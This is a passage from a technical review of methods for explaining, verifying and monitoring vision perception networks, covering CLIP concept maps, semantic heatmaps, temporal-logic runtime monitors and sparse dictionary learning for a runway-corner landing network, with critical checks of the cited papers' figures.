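| groups with a common pattern of neuron activations | 11 | smaller violations overall; different properties fail in different regions |

In the larger regions, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation among the truck properties, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large one. Mangal and colleagues conclude that properties hold only in small regions and that many violations come from unrealistic points in the regions.

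They interpret the smaller violations in the second row as a sign that the network has better reasons when it is right, but the result follows from the geometry alone. Correctly classified trucks are a subset of all the images labelled "truck", so their region lies inside the larger one, and its worst violation cannot be larger. Bounds set by a random half of the images would also reduce the violations or leave them unchanged. At the extreme, two of the eleven regions for trucks and one of the ten for cars had no violations because each contained the embedding of a single image, so a proof for such a region amounts to a test on that image.

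$\varepsilon$ measures the violation at the worst point in a region, not how common violations are, so a property with a large $\varepsilon$ may still be true for over 95% of real trucks. It also grows with the length of $z$, because the division by that length cancels out of the comparison. At the counterexample (6, 6) above, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, but the cosine similarities differ by only 0.02.

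Mangal and colleagues ran a similar check on CLIP itself, with 37 properties for trucks and 32 for cars. They centred each region on the class's average embedding and let every number in it vary by 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations. The solver found a counterexample for every property, even in the smallest regions. The violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest regions to about 6 in the largest. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so vector length must also have affected the results.

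### Regions that fit real images badly

A region defined by 512 separate ranges contains combinations of values that no image produces. For example, one number may be high only for shiny surfaces and another only for fur, but the region still includes points where both are at their maximum. The solver searches for the worst point in the region, so it tends to return one of these combinations. A counterexample may therefore correspond to no image, but a proof still covers every image in the region.

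The same regions can also leave out real images. If the 512 numbers in a CLIP embedding varied independently and followed a bell curve, each would fall within two standard deviations of its average 95.4% of the time, but all 512 would do so for only about 4 images in 100 billion. Real embeddings have correlated entries, so far more images would fit, but the smaller regions in the CLIP check may still contain hardly any photographs of trucks.

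Ranges taken from the lowest and highest values contain all the images that set them, but a new image may fall outside. If 2,000 trucks set the ranges, the next truck has a 2 in 2,001 chance of falling outside the range for any given number, so on average it falls outside about 0.5 of the 512 ranges. If the numbers were independent, about 40% of new trucks would fall outside at least one range, and the proof would not apply to them. Software could check each frame against the bounds with 1,024 simple comparisons and tell an operator whether the proof covers it. Mangal and colleagues suggest another runtime check, which tests the specifications themselves on each image.

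### Whether the map finds concepts or classes

The high rates for the strength predicates could arise even if ResNet18 did not represent wheels. If a network's embedding recorded only which of the ten classes an image belongs to, least squares would map every truck to the average CLIP embedding of trucks, which is presumably closer to "wheels" than to "ears". The predicate would then be true for every image the network recognised as a truck, including one that shows only the cab. This could also explain part of the R² of 0.786, since trucks, frogs and planes have very different CLIP embeddings.

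A comparison within one class would be more informative. RIVAL10 labels the attributes of each image, so researchers could test whether "wheels" scores higher for trucks with visible wheels than for trucks without them. Mangal and colleagues used these labels only to choose the predicates. On a road data set whose only class is "pedestrian", researchers would have to make comparisons within that class.

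The map also has errors of its own. Mangal and colleagues show a plane that ResNet18 mistook for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the image, but its zero-shot classifier also labelled it a ship when given ResNet18's mapped embedding. They present this as evidence that the map is not faithful, meaning that it does not reproduce CLIP's embedding exactly for every image. An exact match would have a drawback, however, because the concept scores would then be identical to CLIP's and could not show where ResNet18 represents an image differently. The map may have correctly carried over ResNet18's mistake about the plane. Hu and colleagues use disagreements of this kind to locate faults, and summarise many strength predicates in semantic heatmaps.

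### Whether the head uses the concept

The property "if the output is truck, wheels outweigh ears" requires wheels to outweigh ears whenever the output is "truck", which can be true even if the head does not rely on wheels. An engineer can partly check whether it does by removing the head's constraints from the linear program. In the hand-worked example, the proof then fails at the point (1, 4), which has more "ears" than "metallic" and was excluded only because the head chooses "cat" there. If $w_2$ had stopped at 2, the left side of the condition would have been at least 0.8 − 2.4 + 2 = 0.4 everywhere, and the proof would have succeeded whatever the head did. Such a proof describes the region but not how the network decides.

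*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example of a concept that is present but probably irrelevant. When a network classified a photograph as a cat, the map of Moayeri and colleagues gave the explanation "cushions", because the cushions took up much of the picture and dominated the embedding.

Their own method, TEXTER, selects the six neurons that contributed most to the output and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It passes this image through the network and the map, then finds the closest text. The explanation for the cat became "whisker spots". This is more convincing, but the possible texts came from language and vision-language models that had been given the predicted class. They will be full of typical cat features, so TEXTER may give a sensible answer even when the network relied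 on something strange.

Canizales and colleagues test more directly whether an output depends on a concept. They map an embedding into CLIP's space, erase the concept, map the result back with a second affine map and run the head again. In the two-dimensional example, the truck has $z$ = (4, 0). Erasing "metallic" while keeping "ears" at zero gives (0, 0), which maps back to $w$ = (−1, 1). The output then changes to "cat", so the truck's label depends on "metallic".

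They look for minimal sets of concepts that are enough to keep the output when all other concepts are removed, and for minimal sets whose removal changes it. "Harbour" alone was enough for some correctly classified ships, and "forest" for some deer. These concepts look like spurious cues, since a ship can also be at sea. An assessor would learn more from these results than from a proof that "metallic" outweighs "ears" for every ship.

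Erasure has weaknesses too. The value −1 in the example could not occur in ResNet18, whose embedding consists of averages of numbers that are never negative, so the head may be responding to an input it would never receive. One of the three erasure methods often changed the output of another network, VGG19, even when no concept was erased, and Canizales and colleagues stopped using it there. They also analysed only images whose output stayed the same when no concept was erased. A single image can have hundreds or thousands of minimal sets, so a developer could pick a reassuring one. Canizales and colleagues reduce this risk by counting how often each set recurs across many images.

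### Applications to roads and runways

No study published up to October 2026 appears to map a road or runway perception network into CLIP's space and verify strength predicates on it. Canizales and colleagues come closest to aviation, using satellite photographs of land such as lakes and pastures. Mavridou and colleagues propose the map for aerospace and vehicles as part of SemaLens, but they again illustrate it with the truck. Their NASA rover example runs CLIP directly on the camera images and counts a traffic cone as present if the similarity is above 0.4, so it does not examine the rover's own perception network.

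Other recent work on driving studies vision-language models themselves. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues use them to recognise elements of the operational design domain without task-specific training. Prompts worked best when they included definitions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and divided the task among several roles. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) looks for concepts inside small vision-language models. Both papers can help engineers judge which driving concepts such a model handles well enough to serve as a reference for another network.

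Some parts of the method would carry over to TaxiNet easily. Its outputs are numbers instead of classes, but a statement such as "the estimated offset is below 1 metre" is also linear if the last layer is linear. The map would be harder to fit, because TaxiNet's three dense layers have only 160 neurons in total, so each is much smaller than CLIP's embedding, and Moayeri and colleagues found that maps into a larger space are less accurate. Taxiing also depends most on the aircraft's position relative to the centreline, and Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that vision-language models still struggle with complex spatial relationships.

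The map needs one embedding per image, but averaging a pedestrian detector's activations over the whole scene would again dilute the signal from a distant person. The strongest concepts would probably be "road" and "buildings". Engineers could get separate concept scores for each person by fitting the map to the part of the activation grid inside each candidate box, with CLIP's embedding of the cropped image as the target.

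## Using concepts to locate faults and monitor outputs

When a classifier labels a truck as a ship, an engineer has to decide what to repair. If the encoder failed to detect the wheels, it needs retraining, probably on more varied images. If the encoder detected them and the head still output "ship", retraining the last layer may be enough. Hu and colleagues try to tell these cases apart with the affine map into CLIP's space, and use strength predicates to find the concepts involved. They use the same predicates to flag doubtful outputs while the network runs.

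### Building and subtracting semantic heatmaps

A semantic heatmap is a table with the same list of concepts along both axes. Each cell stands for one strength predicate, so the 18 attributes of RIVAL10 give 324 cells. For a single image, a cell is 1 if the predicate is true and 0 if it is false. For a group of images, it is the fraction for which the predicate is true. If "metallic > ears" is true for 90 of 100 truck images, its cell is 0.9.

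To compare two groups, software subtracts one heatmap from the other, cell by cell, and takes the absolute value. If "wheels > tail" is true for 95% of correctly classified trucks and 55% of misclassified ones, its cell in this differential heatmap is 0.40. The differential heatmap doesn't show which group had the lower rate, so the engineer has to check the original heatmaps.

ResNet18 classified 474 of the 502 test trucks correctly. As in Mangal and colleagues' study, most predicates of the form "relevant > irrelevant" had high values for these trucks, but several with "text" did not, and neither did "metallic > tail". "Tail > beak" had a high value, although trucks have neither. One of two absent concepts will usually score higher than the other, so predicates like this one are hard to interpret.

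### Encoder or head

The diagnosis treats CLIP as a reference and only uses images that CLIP classifies correctly. For each image that ResNet18 misclassifies, its embedding is mapped into CLIP's space, and CLIP's zero-shot classifier then labels the mapped embedding. If this label is wrong, Hu and colleagues blame the encoder. If it is right, the embedding still contained enough information to identify the class, so they blame the head. When both parts are at fault, they count the case as an encoder error, because a repaired encoder would need a new head anyway.

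Two ship images that ResNet18 misclassified show the difference between encoder and head errors. CLIP recognised both ships from the images. When given the mapped embedding instead, it classified the first as a frog, which places the error in the encoder. It classified the second as a ship, although ResNet18's output was "dog", which places the error in the head.

ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, 145 of which CLIP classified correctly. The method attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. It gave no diagnosis for the other 18 images, which probably include some of the hardest.

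Hu and colleagues checked the method by damaging ResNet18 on purpose. They gave a few neurons random weights and ran the diagnosis on the errors that followed:

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 61 | 84 |
| encoder (two neurons in every convolutional layer) | 4,271 | 405 |
| head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual Block 3, counted as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
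| Residual Block 3, counted as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

Damaging the whole encoder or the head gave the expected results, but these were easy tests. Both networks got about 95% of the usable images wrong, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. An encoder that badly damaged presumably produces mapped embeddings close to noise. CLIP would still pick the right class for about one in ten of them, so chance alone could explain the 405 head errors.

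The head experiment also shows how reliable the map is. The encoder and the map were unchanged, so at most 61 of the 101 errors attributed to the encoder can be errors of the original network. The undamaged network classified the other 40 or more images correctly, so its encoder had worked and the method was wrong to attribute these errors to it. That is a low rate for more than 4,500 images. However, the map may fail more often on images that are hard to classify, so some of the original 61 errors could also have been wrongly attributed to the encoder.

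The method failed when the damage was in Residual Block 3, a group of layers inside the encoder, attributing 72% of the errors to the head. When Hu and colleagues moved the dividing line so that the block belonged to the head, that share rose to 90%. They take this rise as a sign that trying several dividing lines could help to locate a faulty layer. But an engineer who did not already know where the damage was would see most of the errors attributed to the head both times, and would probably search the wrong layers first.

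One possible reason is that the method only tests whether CLIP can still recognise the class from the embedding, so it cannot detect which weights are faulty. Moderate damage to earlier layers may shift the embedding enough that the existing head misclassifies it, while CLIP still recognises the class. Training a new head on the shifted embeddings might then repair the network, even though the fault is in the earlier layers. "Head error" is therefore more useful as a hint about what to retrain first than for locating the fault.

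The diagnosis was more one-sided for adversarial images, which an attacker alters too slightly for people to notice. Under an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, ResNet18 got every test image wrong, and 93% of the errors counted as encoder errors. For trucks, the attack hardly affected "rectangular > horns" and "long > ears", but it did affect most of the relevant predicates, including "wheels > tail" and "metallic > long-snout".

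Changes in light are a greater obstacle for driving. The version of CLIP in the study had only 14.8% robust accuracy against changes in brightness. The diagnosis works only when CLIP is right about the original image, so it may be unavailable for many pictures taken at dusk or in low sun.

### Wheels and text in misclassified trucks

ResNet18 misclassified 28 trucks, and CLIP recognised 22 of them. The method attributed eight of these 22 errors to the encoder and 14 to the head. Hu and colleagues built a heatmap for each group and subtracted it from the heatmap of the correctly classified trucks.

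For the encoder errors, ten relevant predicates differed by 0.25 to 0.45. Four of them compared "wheels" with an irrelevant concept, such as "tail" or "wings", and another four compared "text" with an irrelevant concept. Hu and colleagues infer that the network has trouble specifically with images containing wheels or text. For the head errors, only two relevant predicates differed by more than 0.2, which is consistent with the encoder having represented the concepts.

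However, these groups are small. Among eight images, a difference of 0.25 to 0.45 corresponds to two to four trucks, and a single truck with a weak "wheels" score can change all four wheel predicates at once. Hu and colleagues also report that the average difference over all 324 cells was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. Group size could produce the same pattern. If a predicate is true for 80% of trucks, random groups of eight will differ from that figure by 0.12 on average, and random groups of 14 by 0.09.

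The wheels may also have been hidden or outside the picture. An engineer could check by building another heatmap of the same eight images from CLIP's own embeddings. If "wheels" is strong there but weak in the mapped embeddings, the encoder or the map lost it. Hu and colleagues suggest using the result to collect more pictures of wheels for retraining, but it makes sense to run this check first.

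### Flagging errors at runtime

The true class of a new image is unavailable at runtime, so a monitor has to work from the output label. For each label, Hu and colleagues prepare two heatmaps, one from images that received the label correctly and one from images that received it wrongly. They set each cell to 1 if its value is at least 0.6 and to 0 otherwise. The monitor computes the new image's heatmap and measures its intersection over union with both, counting cells instead of pixels. It flags the image if its heatmap is closer to the one from wrongly labelled images.

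Suppose the only concepts are "wheels", "metallic" and "ears". The heatmap for correct trucks has a 1 for "wheels > ears", "metallic > ears" and "wheels > metallic". The heatmap for false trucks has a 1 for "metallic > ears" and "metallic > wheels". In a new image, "metallic" scores highest, followed by "wheels" and then "ears". The new heatmap and the one for correct trucks both have a 1 in two cells, out of four cells where at least one of them does, so their similarity is 0.5. With the heatmap for false trucks, it is two cells out of three, or 0.67. The monitor flags the image because its heatmap is more similar to the one for false trucks.

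The calculation takes little compute because the monitor uses only the affine map and a few similarities, not CLIP's image encoder. Against the attack that fooled ResNet18 every time, it flagged 67.8% of the altered images and passed 79.2% of the unaltered ones. However, the developers need examples of the attack in advance to build the error heatmaps.

In their introduction, Hu and colleagues claim a detection accuracy of about 80% for both adversarial images and ordinary misclassifications. Their results table doesn't clearly support this for misclassifications. In its "total" row, the monitor flags only 16.3% of misclassified images and passes 95.1% of correctly classified ones. But the detection rates for the ten classes range from 50% to 100%, so their average can't be 16.3%. For the adversarial attacks, the totals do match the class averages. The total for misclassifications must come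 from a different calculation, perhaps one that uses a single pair of heatmaps for all classes, but the paper doesn't explain it. Hu and colleagues say the total is low because there were few misclassifications, which made the heatmaps less precise, but this should have affected the class figures as well.

The figures for individual classes are also uncertain. Hu and colleagues kept a quarter of the images for this test, which leaves about 41 errors, or roughly four per class, so the 80% for trucks could mean four out of five. For horses, the monitor caught half of the errors but also flagged 92.3% of the correct outputs.

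An operator would mainly want to know how many alarms are real. A quarter of the test set is about 1,250 images, of which ResNet18 classified about 1,209 correctly. The class averages are 74% of errors flagged and 72% of correct outputs passed. With these and with the table's total, the results would be:

| | With the table's total | With the class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged, of 41 | 7 | 30 |
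| Correct outputs flagged, of 1,209 | 59 | 336 |
| Share of alarms that are real errors | about 10% | about 8% |
| Error rate before monitoring | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Error rate among images that pass | 2.9% | 1.2% |

On either reading, only about one alarm in ten flags a real error, because correct outputs are far more common than wrong ones. The second version reduces the error rate substantially, but it rejects 29% of all images. The alarms would be even less informative with a more accurate network. If only one output in 1,000 were wrong, the second version would raise more than 300 false alarms for every correct one.

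CLIP would be a much better monitor on these images. Running it beside ResNet18 and flagging every disagreement would catch at least the 145 images that ResNet18 misclassified and CLIP classified correctly, which make up 89% of ResNet18's errors. CLIP's overall accuracy of 98.79% implies only about 42 false alarms in the test set. However, Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too demanding to run in operation.

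Comparing ResNet18's label with the one CLIP gives the mapped embedding would take less computation, though they did not test this. This check would flag all 84 head errors. Judging by the experiment with the damaged head, it would raise fewer than about 150 false alarms in the whole test set, so at least a third of its alarms would be real. None of these estimates covers objects outside the ten classes, which are the subject of out-of-model-scope detection.

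### SemaLens and the rover

Mavridou and colleagues proposed SemaLens at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2025. It would combine heatmaps with tools for testing and monitoring. Their paper presents it as a research idea and does not evaluate how well the combination works.

The coverage tool needs no labelled images. An image covers a feature if its similarity to the feature's caption exceeds a user-chosen threshold. If only 40 of 10,000 road images cover "wet road at dusk", the engineer can collect more images of that kind. The tool can also use the perception network's embeddings, mapped into CLIP's space. If CLIP's own embeddings showed rain in 500 images but the mapped embeddings showed it in only 50, the network might be representing rain badly, or the mapping might be losing that information.

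The monitor checks sequences of images with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "always" and "eventually". In the rover example, the rover must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model rewrites this requirement in restricted English and offers several readings, and an engineer chooses the intended one. Software then turns the chosen reading into a formula, and the formula into an automaton that changes state with each image. CLIP's similarity scores provide the automaton's two inputs for each image: whether the rover is on the path and whether it has reached the cone. In the sequence that Mavridou and colleagues show, the requirement is satisfied from the third image onward.

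Temporal logic can magnify CLIP's mistakes. If the formula requires a cone to appear at some point, CLIP can satisfy it by mistaking a single orange bucket for a cone. If the chance of such a mistake is 1% per image and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 images is 63%. The requirement also has no deadline, so a rover that gets stuck has not yet violated it. A usable version would need a time limit and probably several detections in a row.

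*Vision and Language* (2026) studies a related use of captions in driving, as a fast warning signal for hazards of any category.

### Embedding temporal logic

Some situations are easier to show in a picture than to describe in a caption. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) introduces embedding temporal logic, which defines its basic statements through reference images, and tries it on robot planning. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the logic to runtime monitoring.

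The engineer provides one or more pictures of a situation, such as a robot gripper that has not grasped an object, and an encoder turns them into target embeddings. The statement "not grasped" is true for a new image if its embedding is within $\epsilon$ of the nearest target. In one example, $\epsilon$ is 0.409 and four consecutive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the margins ($\epsilon$ minus the distance) are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.018. The value of the formula "always not grasped" is the smallest margin. It becomes negative at the fourth image, in which the gripper has closed on the object, so the monitor raises an alert.

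The threshold can be set from labelled recordings, either by choosing the value with the best F1 score or by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often the monitor misses the situation. For each recorded run, conformal prediction uses the largest distance among the images that show the situation, since a smaller threshold would miss at least one of them. With 40 runs and an allowed failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. In at least 90% of new runs, the monitor should then recognise every image that shows the situation. This guarantee assumes the new runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, and it does not limit false detections.

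Kapoor and colleagues compared the monitor with other methods on robot arms:

| Task | F1, embedding temporal logic | F1, best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| Moving an object past a wall (simulated) | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Five tasks from real recordings (average) | 0.813 | 0.390 |

The simulated results used the threshold with the best F1 score. With the conformal threshold, the average over the three simulated tasks fell from 0.817 to 0.789, almost the same as the best competitor's 0.790. On the real recordings, the monitor used an encoder trained on the same data collection, while its competitor was a small general-purpose vision-language model. The large gap may therefore be due as much to the encoder as to the logic.

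A further test on real recordings shows that a monitor can score well on a sequence even when one of its components is useless. The monitor had to recognise when a gripper held an object and when it had released it. For "released", its recall was 100% but its precision only 16.2%, because an open gripper looks much the same before grasping as after letting go. These figures imply that the monitor reported a release in practically every image. It still confirmed the order "hold, then release" in all the recordings, because a monitor that almost always reports a release will also report one after the grasp. Kapoor and colleagues had selected only recordings in which the gripper grasped and then released something, so the perfect score doesn't show that the monitor could detect a missing release.

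The closest Kapoor and colleagues came to testing a road vehicle or aircraft was an experiment with a simulated car that steers at constant speed on a flat surface. The monitor recognised 94% of the images taken inside the zone around an obstacle, but 31% of its detections of that zone were false. It agreed with the true position in 96.5% of images, but a monitor that never detected the zone would have agreed in about 93%, because these figures imply that the car was in the zone in only about 7% of images.

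Reference images also have a drawback for semantic explanation, because they show more than the concept they are meant to represent. A picture of an aircraft to the left of the centreline also shows particular weather, light and tarmac, and another image's distance from that picture may depend on all of these. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret statements about such distances.

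*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by training a network to estimate physical quantities, such as the clearance ahead. Conformal prediction supplies a safety margin for each estimate, and the monitor certifies a moment as safe only if the estimates, minus their margins, still meet the requirement. Engineers can combine the quantities into new requirements without retraining the network. The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated pedestrian crossing and on Waymo recordings of real traffic, which they redrew as small bird's-eye images instead of using camera pictures.

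At a randomly chosen moment, the monitor's lower bound on safety is guaranteed to be correct with a probability of at least 90%. This can still leave many dangerous moments undetected. One safety-critical requirement was satisfied 96% of the time in the Waymo data, and one version of the monitor certified 31.9% of the remaining, unsafe moments as safe. It still met the 90% guarantee because unsafe moments were rare. A stricter guarantee that covers every moment of a recording eliminated these false certifications but reduced the share of moments the monitor could certify from 85% to 52%.

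*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess whether a planned path is safe from a camera image with the path drawn on it. The model's probabilities may be overconfident, so the method calibrates them to keep the chance of missing an unsafe path below a limit the user chooses. The monitor may also output "safe or unsafe" when the result is uncertain, so its usefulness depends on how often it does so.

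## Discovering concepts without labels

A list of concepts written in advance can miss an unexpected cue, such as the crossing runway that disrupted TaxiNet. Sparse dictionary learning instead searches the embeddings for directions that recur across many images, and people try to name these directions afterwards.

### Writing an embedding as a few atoms

Single neurons are poor units for such a search, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, therefore assume that concepts correspond to directions, and write each embedding $z$ as a weighted sum:

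$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_m d_m$$

The directions $d_1$ to $d_m$ are called atoms, and together they form a dictionary. A dictionary usually has more atoms than the embedding has dimensions, but only a few of the weights $x$ are non-zero for each embedding. The embedding of a patch of a runway image might combine one atom for painted stripes, one for tarmac and one for haze.

With the embeddings as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the atoms as the columns of $D$ and the weights as the columns of $X$, the task is

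$$\min_{D,X} \|Z - DX\|_F^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero weights per column of } X$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. K-SVD, a classical algorithm for this problem, alternates between two steps:

1. It keeps the atoms fixed and chooses the weights. A procedure called matching pursuit takes the atom with the largest dot product with the embedding (ignoring the sign), subtracts that atom's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder until it has used $k$ atoms.
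2. It improves the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the embeddings that use it, subtracts the contributions of all other atoms, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits what is left. A singular value decomposition supplies this direction and the new weights.

Suppose $k$ is 1 and the dictionary starts with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6). For four embeddings, the first step gives:

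| Embedding | Dot products with the atoms | Atom chosen | Remainder | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5, 0, 4 | first | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (4, −3) | 4, −3, 5 | third | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 0 | second | (3, 0) | 9 |
| (6, 8) | 6, 8, 0 | second | (6, 0) | 36 |

The last two embeddings use the second atom and lie on one line. The second step therefore replaces (0, 1) with (0.6, 0.8) and sets the weights to 5 and 10, which reduces the total error from 45 to 0. Real embeddings never line up this well, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

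With $k$ = 2, the algorithm would have missed this direction, because it could have written (3, 4) as three times the first atom plus four times the second. The error would have been zero, so neither atom would have changed. A low error therefore doesn't prove that the atoms are the units the network uses.

A sparse autoencoder learns the same kind of dictionary with a small neural network. In the standard version, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it, an encoder computes the weights $h = \text{ReLU}(W_E z + b_E)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding as $\hat z = W_D h + b_D$. The columns of $W_D$ are the atoms. Training minimises

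$$\|z - \hat z\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The second term is the sum of the weights, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. For a new image, the encoder needs only one matrix multiplication, while matching pursuit has to search. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a classifier of aircraft images.

Researchers can test whether such a search finds concepts people would recognise by hiding a set of labels and checking how many of the labelled concepts it recovers. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, and the embeddings of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Sparse autoencoders matched the labelled concepts better than clustering and two other decompositions on almost all measures. The test can't cover concepts that nobody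 has labelled, which are the ones a safety engineer hopes to discover.

### A network that locates runway corners

Valentin's team at Stanford applied K-SVD to a network for vision-based landing. The network takes an image of the runway during the approach and locates the runway's four corners, which other software uses to calculate the aircraft's position. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image, so an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the flight path.

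The images come from LARDv2, a data set described in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) and built from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. It has about 110,000 images of approaches to 260 airports, taken from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold. All five sources use the same scenario file of aircraft positions, so they show largely the same approaches. A runway's position can differ by a few metres between sources, which would make shared labels inaccurate, so Bougacha and colleagues measured the runway corners separately in each. They included only good weather because some of the sources can't simulate anything else. Valentin and colleagues used every source except Flight Simulator.

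The encoder is DINOv2-S, a pretrained vision transformer. It cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches and produces an embedding of 384 numbers for each. The head has one weight vector per corner, which gives every patch a score. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the estimated corner is the average of the patch centres, weighted by these shares. If two neighbouring patches with centres at pixels 105 and 119 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the horizontal estimate is 108.5. The network can therefore locate a corner more precisely than the 14-pixel width of a patch.

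The head has only about 1,500 weights, so the encoder must do nearly all of the processing. On test images, the median error was 1.9 pixels. The mean was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because a minority of hard images had large errors. A version trained from random weights had a median error of 3.2 pixels. In both cases, the researchers cropped the images so that the runway was always in the picture, assuming that an earlier component would have found it.

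### Separating content from style

The dictionary has 512 atoms, and each patch may use eight of them. Valentin and colleagues fitted it mostly to the patches with the largest shares in the head, because background patches are almost a hundred times as common and would have dominated the fit. The atoms explained over 90% of the variation in other patches selected the same way.

They then divided the atoms into content, such as runway edges and threshold markings, and style, such as the colours of a particular satellite provider. An atom that is active equally often in all four image sources probably responds to something they share, while an atom concentrated in one probably responds to that source's appearance. They measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the four activation rates divided by their mean. An atom active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches from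 the four sources has a coefficient of 0.71/5 = 0.14, while rates of 12%, 1%, 1% and 2% give 4.64/4 = 1.16. Atoms with coefficients below the median count as content and the rest as style.

The patches that activated each atom most strongly seemed to support the division between content and style. Content atoms responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and style atoms to rendering artefacts and ground textures. However, the paper shows only eight of the 512 atoms, from a set it calls "slightly curated".

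Splitting at the median makes half of the atoms content by definition. If the encoder had learned 500 atoms for textures and 12 for runways, 256 would still be classified as content. The test also can't distinguish a runway from anything else that all four sources show. The sources depict the same airports, so an atom for a motorway beside the runway or a terminal to its left would count as content, although it is a spurious cue. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the good weather causes a similar problem, since an atom that responds to clear skies would look like content. "Content" in this study therefore means "stable across four image sources", which is weaker than "relevant to landing".

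### Whether linear weight measures use

The next question is which atoms the head uses. Valentin and colleagues give each atom a reliance score, where $W$ holds the head's four weight vectors:

$$\text{score}_j = \|W d_j\| \cdot \text{mean}(|x_j|)$$

The first factor is large if the head's weights align with the atom, and the second is large if the atom is often or strongly active. Content atoms accounted for 81.7% of the total score in the pretrained network and 79.8% in the one trained from random weights. These shares are statistically indistinguishable even though the second network's median error was much larger, so a high share doesn't show that a network works well.

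The reliance score is also an imperfect measure of use, because adding the same amount to every patch's score leaves the softmax shares unchanged. For example, an atom for haze might have a weight of 0.5 in every patch, and an atom for a runway corner a weight of 10 in only one patch out of 256. If the head aligns equally well with both, the haze atom's reliance score is 0.5 and the corner atom's is only 0.04, even though the haze atom has no effect on the estimate and the corner atom may determine it.

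Content atoms may also have higher reliance scores for a reason unrelated to the head. An atom that is active in most patches of every source cannot vary much between sources, so it tends to be classified as content, and its frequency also raises its reliance score. Repeating the calculation with random head weights would take a few minutes and show how much of the 81.7% comes from this effect, but the paper does not include this test.

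Finally, the score covers only the last, linear step. The encoder may use shadows or colours to compute a "runway edge" atom, which might then fail in unfamiliar light even if the head puts all its weight on content. Removing atoms one by one and measuring the corner error would test the head better, but Valentin and colleagues leave this to future work.

They present separating content from style as a minimum requirement for an acceptable model, which seems right. An assessor would have good reason to object to a network that failed this test. Passing is only weak evidence that a model is acceptable, since a network that locates runways by the motorway beside them could also pass.

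### Out-of-model-scope detection

The atoms can also serve as a runtime monitor. Valentin and colleagues call an image out of model scope if the network's representation lacks the content on which the head relies. An image could lie well within the operational design domain and still fail this check. (European aviation guidance asks for monitoring of a system's internal picture of the situation, alongside its inputs and outputs.)

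The monitor averages the patch embeddings, using the head's own shares as weights, and finds the eight atoms that best describe the result. A logistic regression then estimates the probability that the image is in scope:

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0, \; \beta_j \ge 0$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Because of the constraints, an image counts as out of scope unless enough supporting atoms are active. Suppose $b$ is −3, an atom for threshold stripes has a weight of 2.5, and one for tarmac edges has a weight of 2. With both active, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. With only the stripes active, the sum is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. Unlike a single anomaly score, this shows an engineer which atom was missing.

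The in-scope images for training and testing the monitor were the usual crops. The out-of-scope images were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. At one setting, the monitor needed an average of only 34 atoms, and 78% of them were content atoms, compared with 50% for a random choice. The chance that an in-scope image scored higher than an out-of-scope one (the AUROC) was 0.96.

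That is a good score on an easy task. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a balanced threshold would catch about 89% of the out-of-scope images and reject 11% of the usable ones, which is too many for a landing approach. The paper compares the monitor only with chance. It mentions but doesn't test monitors that measure an embedding's distance from the training data or the disagreement among several networks. An even simpler baseline would check whether the head spreads its shares over many patches, as it probably does when there are no corners to find.

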